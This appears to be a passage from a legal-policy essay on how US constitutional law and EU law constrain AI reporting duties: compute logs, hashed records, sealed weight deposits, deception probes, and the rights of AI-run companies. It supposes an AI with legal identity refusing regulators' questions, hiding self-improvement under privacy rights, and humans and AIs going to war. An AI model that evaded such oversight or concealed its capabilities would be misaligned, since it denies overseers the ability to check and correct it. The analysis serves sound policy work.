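A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, and the First Amendment protects companies as well as people. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three tests that courts use:

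- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** (1985) is the most lenient. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

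*Zauderer* concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Judges disagree about how far the test extends beyond misleading advertisements.

Later cases have narrowed the test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made some pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, because abortion is a controversial subject. A 2010 federal law required public companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The federal appeals court in Washington let most of that reporting duty stand, but in 2014 and again in 2015 it struck down a requirement to declare that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", objecting that this made a company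 "confess blood on its hands". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

#### Recent challenges

The first test for AI is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. xAI sued to stop it, but in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose among models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI also argued that "high-level summary" was too vague, but Bernal thought the list of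 topics after it made the duty clear enough.

He added that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of later winning on its speech claim. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a November hearing (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

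The judges at the hearing cited two recent decisions of their own court. One, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (August 2025), upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price rises. Judge Lucy Koh's opinion treated these reports as commercial speech because they give economic information about products on the market. The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

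The second decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 2026), is the more useful guide to an AI reporting law because it sorts disclosures by type. A California law requires large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions (Scope 1), emissions from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and emissions by suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3). The court found that the Scope 1 and 2 requirements were probably constitutional because they concern facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional because it concerns what other people do. The court also ruled against a companion law on climate-related financial risk because it demands predictive and subjective judgements, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit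 Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). These rulings were preliminary. One judge would have blocked the emissions law entirely, arguing that a disclosure doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

#### What an AI would have to report

Tern's report would contain items of each type. The chips it owns are part of its own operations, like Scope 1 emissions, and the chips it rents resemble the electricity in Scope 2. What customers later do with the models Tern trains for them is closer to Scope 3. A duty to estimate how likely a training run was to cause a catastrophe would require the kind of prediction that the court objected to in the financial-risk law. A reporting duty limited to chips, hours, hashes and assets therefore has a good chance of being upheld, and regulators can also check those entries best.

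The state would still need evidence that the duty works. In the emissions case, the court accepted studies showing that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by roughly 7 to 8 percent, but nobody has comparable evidence for compute logs.

Keeping the reports confidential could make them harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit allowed the emissions and drug-price reports because investors and buyers can use them, but only the regulator would see Tern's hashes and incident details. In 2024 the same court blocked a California law that made online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. Only the state would have seen those assessments, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied. That law required companies to give opinions, and courts seldom treat tax returns or routine safety records as protected speech, but a confidential report isn't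 necessarily safer constitutionally than a public one.

An A-corp might have weaker speech rights than a developer. The Supreme Court has largely justified corporate speech rights by pointing to the people who speak through companies, whereas AIs would write an A-corp's filings. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution, yet American courts enforce their contracts. Lawmakers could therefore give AIs contract and property rights without speech rights. An AI with legal identity could claim the same protection as a person, but the law also requires people to make some disclosures, such as tax returns.

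Handing over an existing file does not require anyone to state anything, so challenges to duties to produce logs and weights would rest more on the law of searches and property.

### Searches

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The leading case on routine filings is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and later demanded reports showing how they had complied. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, holding that an agency may require a company's records if it has legal authority to investigate, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to suspect a breach, and may ask just to check that the company is obeying the law. A monthly compute report would easily meet this test.

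Officials who want to read a company's records on the spot face a stricter rule. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The city could still demand the registers if it gave hotels that chance.

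A hearing would do little to hinder a compute regulator if the log were well designed. Tern might use the delay to rewrite its records, but the hourly hashes at the registry would expose any changes, and deleting the log would carry its own penalty. Regulators could also have Tern deposit a copy of its weights at once and allow a hearing before anyone opens it.

#### Closely regulated industries

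The main exception covers closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed officers to inspect a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The court required a substantial government interest, a need for surprise inspections, and rules that limit inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would. By the court's count in *Patel*, it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

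Developers could argue that AI doesn't belong on this list, since laws aimed specifically at advanced models are few and recent. The argument is weaker for A-corps, because their owners would be choosing a legal form that had always come with inspections, much as a gun dealer accepts inspections along with a licence.

Lower courts have considered whether continuous monitoring falls within the exception for closely regulated industries. In 2016 a federal appeals court, treating trucking as such an industry, upheld a rule requiring trucks to carry electronic devices that automatically record driving time. The rule was a response to some drivers falsifying their paper logs. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring satellite trackers on charter fishing boats. It held that the agency lacked the authority to issue the rule, and also had serious doubts about whether the rule complied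 with the Fourth Amendment. An A-corp's compute log resembles the driver's log. Software that reads an AI's reasoning all day would reveal far more than a log or a tracker, and would need tighter limits on what officials may see.

Power readings raise a similar issue. The city of Naperville, Illinois, installed electricity meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search because they reveal what people do at home. It found the search reasonable because the city used the readings to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. A data centre operator has a weaker privacy interest than a resident, but a regulator that used power readings to impose penalties could not rely on the city's justification.

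Tern probably could not object if its cloud provider handed over Tern's bills. Since *United States v. Miller* (1976), bank customers have generally had no Fourth Amendment claim over business records held by their bank. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for detailed histories of where a person's phone has been, and a cloud customer might ask for another exception for second-by-second readings of chip activity.

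Copying the weights of an AI with legal identity might be more like taking a sample from a person's body than photocopying a file. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed police to take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, partly because the laboratory used it only to identify them. A hash of the weights also identifies an AI and reveals little else. A full copy would be more like reading the whole genome, and an AI with a person's rights could demand that officials have some reason to suspect it before they make one.

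### Self-incrimination

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not compel a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that companies do not have this privilege. The court reasoned that the state grants a company special powers and must be able to find out whether the company has abused them. This reasoning applies fully to an A-corp, which would get its right to trade from the same government that demands its logs.

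The human owner also cannot use his own privilege against self-incrimination to shield the company's records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the sole shareholder of two companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court made him produce them, though it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had done so. The owner of an A-corp would also have to hand over its logs. But the government could not compel the owner to give evidence about what he personally knew, so an owner who had helped to falsify a log might be able to refuse to certify it.

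#### Records the law requires

Even if an AI had a privilege against self-incrimination, that privilege might not protect much of its log. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a fruit and vegetable wholesaler could not use the privilege to withhold his sales records, because wartime price controls required him to keep them for a legitimate regulatory purpose.

The court limited this rule in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law made professional gamblers register and pay a tax, and gave prosecutors the list of those who paid. Since gambling was illegal in almost every state, registering amounted to a confession. The court held that the privilege was a complete defence for a gambler who did not register. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, the court upheld a hit-and-run law that made drivers stop and give their names after an accident. That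 duty applied to all drivers, and most accidents are not crimes.

The difference between gamblers and drivers affects how lawmakers should word an AI's duties. If an AI had to report "any change to the weights that no human approved", only lawbreakers would have anything to report, as with the gamblers. A safer rule would make every AI report every change and name whoever approved it, so that an unapproved change would show up as a blank in a routine form.

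Lawmakers could also avoid the problem by keeping the penalties civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator reported a spill, as the law required, and the government used the report to fine him $500. The Supreme Court held that the privilege didn't apply because the fine was a civil penalty. But courts can treat a penalty as criminal if it is punitive enough, even if lawmakers label it civil. The severe penalties that Salib and Goldstein propose, which scale with the power gained instead of the harm done, might count as criminal.

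#### Files or testimony

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination covers testimony, meaning communications that state facts or reveal what someone knows. It does not cover physical evidence. The Supreme Court let police take a drunk-driving suspect's blood in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), and it held in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that the privilege doesn't protect the contents of voluntarily written documents.

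Under this distinction, an AI's stored weights and past logs are existing files, while its answers to a regulator's new questions look like testimony. Activations that a regulator records during questioning fall somewhere in between. In *Schmerber* the court warned that lie detectors measure bodily changes but may draw out testimony. A probe that looks for signs of deception in those activations works in much the same way.

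None of this matters for a developer's model, because the model is the developer's property and questioning it is legally like testing a car. An A-corp might be even more exposed than an ordinary company, because its AI managers would have no personal privilege against self-incrimination. When officials send questions to an ordinary company, individual employees can refuse to give answers that would incriminate them, and the company then has to find someone else to reply.

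An AI with legal identity could refuse to answer officials' questions. Officials might then put the same questions to a deposited copy and argue that they were only examining a file. If the copy would give the same answers as the original, the privilege would no longer protect the original. A law that gave AIs the privilege would therefore also have to cover their copies, at least when officials question a copy about the original's past conduct.

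### Property in weights and logs

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that trade secrets can count as property under this clause because of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it from competitors. Unreleased weights seem to meet this definition easily, since a rival who obtained them would save the whole cost of training.

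Monsanto had given the government health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and the court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after the law changed was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell. The usual remedy for a taking was payment, so the company could not stop the disclosure.

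*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that the state cannot attach such terms to everything. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish them if doing so might reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck the law down because the companies had long been free to sell cigarettes in the state, so Massachusetts had given them nothing of value in exchange for the ingredient lists.

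The Oregon drug case went the other way. Oregon may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, and the drug companies argued that any such publication would be a taking. By December 2023 they had labelled more than 10,500 items as trade secrets, and the state had published none. Koh applied the usual test for regulations that reduce the value of property, which weighs the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of these factors supported the companies' challenge to the law as a whole. Their trade association, PhRMA (2026), told the Supreme Court that this reasoning would leave drug makers with no takings claim over their secrets. If the justices take the case, they may decide whether firms in heavily regulated industries can reasonably expect their secrets to stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's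 *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

A sealed deposit of weights is easier to defend than any of these laws because the developer can still use and sell the model, and its rivals learn nothing. The legal risk rises if officials share the weights with a competitor or run the model for the government's own purposes, since the government would be getting for free what it would otherwise have to buy. A deposit law should forbid both uses. It should also specify who pays if someone steals the copy, because a theft the government never intended might not count as a taking.

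A developer's claim also depends on when it trained the model. If it trained the model before the law existed, it can say that it invested billions of dollars without expecting to share it. A developer that trained its model later would have known the terms, but it could cite the tobacco case and argue that it was already free to sell AI services and got nothing in return for sharing. An A-corp would have a weaker claim because registration would give it rights it could not otherwise have, much as Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides. If the A-corp rented its model, the claim over the weights would belong to the developer.

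The doctrine may not fit an AI with legal identity at all. The AI's weights could be closer to a body than to a possession, and people do not own their bodies the way they own a car.

### European law

EU law limits officials' use of the information they collect more explicitly than American law does. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary information, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A European regulator that wanted to keep copies of weights for five years would have to show that it still needed them, for example because it could still impose a fine.

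European companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves, which American companies lack. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission was investigating a suspected plastics cartel. The EU's highest court held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove its guilt, but need not admit the infringement. The court allowed questions about who had attended meetings but rejected some about the purpose of the measures discussed there.

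On this approach, an investigator could ask Tern how many chips it used on March 3 and which weights resulted, but Tern might be able to refuse to say whether it had meant to make itself more capable. A routine log would partly solve this problem, because Tern would have to record a purpose for every job before anyone suspected Tern of wrongdoing, and the log would then be an existing document that it must produce.

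Individuals have a stronger right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the same court held that a person under investigation for insider dealing may stay silent if their answers could lead to a penalty of a criminal nature. An A-corp's owner could rely on that ruling when facing comparable penalties, and perhaps an AI with legal identity could too.

### Whether AIs should have privacy rights

Lawmakers would decide which rights AIs get, so they could also decide how much of this protection to extend to them. Salib and Goldstein argue against giving AIs comprehensive privacy rights or a right to improve themselves. They warn that an AI could use privacy to hide its development of powerful new capabilities, and that secrecy makes conflict more likely because each side finds it harder to judge its chances of winning. They cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey's observation that wars usually begin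 when nations disagree about their relative strength.

In their example of a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources, peace is possible when both sides think the odds are even. But if each side privately puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects to get 56 percent of the original resources by fighting, and no division can give both sides that much. Peace requires the two estimates to add up to no more than 125 percent. Accurate reports would help bring their sum back towards 100 percent.

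But accurate information can also start a war. Suppose reports show that the AI's chance of winning a war is 50 percent today but will reach 70 percent next year. Humans can expect 40 percent by fighting now, but if they wait, they may have to accept a settlement that leaves them little more than 24 percent. The reports would give them a reason to attack at once. Disclosure therefore works best alongside primary duties that stop the AI's power from growing so fast.

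Some secrets also make peace more stable. Nuclear powers reveal roughly how many missile submarines they have but hide their locations, so that no enemy can destroy them all in a first strike. A human government that knew every weakness of an AI might likewise be tempted to attack it. This is a reason to disclose an AI's overall capabilities and resources but protect details that would mainly help an attacker, such as its signing keys.

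Salib and Goldstein reject only "comprehensive" privacy rights, which leaves room for narrower ones. These could be modeled on the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to interfere with someone's privacy if the interference has a legal basis, serves an aim such as public safety, and is necessary and proportionate. If AIs had such a right, a regulator could probably justify a compute log easily. It would have more trouble justifying permanent access to everything an AI writes to itself when spot checks would do. The disadvantage is that an AI with good lawyers could delay every demand by contesting it, and a six-month dispute might outlast the danger that prompted it.

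This reasoning treats privacy as a tool for keeping humans safe. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that human safety is not all that matters and that AI welfare may eventually count morally too. But they say nobody knows whether AIs will have welfare or what it would consist of. Denying people privacy is wrong partly because they care about it for its own sake. If AIs do not, denying it to them may do little harm.

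This is a reasonable starting point, but given the uncertainty, the denial could turn out to be a serious wrong. Monitoring of written reasoning would be the hardest duty to reconcile with full moral status. Human-rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Because the right is absolute, a regulator could not justify the monitoring by weighing it against public safety.

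Lawmakers could give AIs some protection now without settling the matter. The limits on access and use that protect users' privacy could also protect an AI's own interests, with little extra burden. But lawmakers should not let an AI keep its chips, weights or capabilities secret while its welfare is speculative and hidden self-improvement is a real danger.

### Records and copies abroad

A regulator may have a clear right to a record but be unable to obtain it because it is in another country. American courts look more at who controls a document than at where it is. In the early 1980s, a federal court ordered the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia to produce records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law forbade their release. The court fined the bank $25,000 a day until it complied, for a total of more than $1.8 million. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies a similar principle to cloud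 and communications companies, which must produce data they control wherever they store it.

Such orders can conflict with other countries' laws. The EU's data protection law recognises a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, though a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. A cloud provider in Frankfurt could therefore be penalised in America for withholding Tern's records and in Europe for sending them. American courts weigh the foreign law, the importance of the records and whether there is another way to get them, but can still order the provider to produce them. Replacing customers' names with codes would reduce the conflict without removing it, since coded records may still count as personal data.

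Threatening to withdraw market access can work where court orders fail. For years China did not let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to bar trading in the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator reported that it had full access for the first time. A government could similarly suspend an A-corp's registration if it rented chips from a provider that would not confirm its logs. This threat would have little effect on an A-corp that does no business in the country.

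A developer outside the EU that sells a general-purpose model there must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documentation available to officials for ten years. An A-corp could have instances on three continents and no office anywhere, so a rule based on its physical location would be easy to avoid. The country that registers it could instead require a local representative, local assets that a court can seize, and a current copy of the log kept within its borders.

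Weights are more difficult, because each country's copy would be another target for thieves. A government might also refuse to let a foreign regulator hold them. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the most advanced unpublished weights, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A single sealed copy that regulators from several countries could test under agreed conditions would avoid most of the duplication. The regulators would have to agree in advance on who could open it, since the government holding it could refuse the others access during a dispute.
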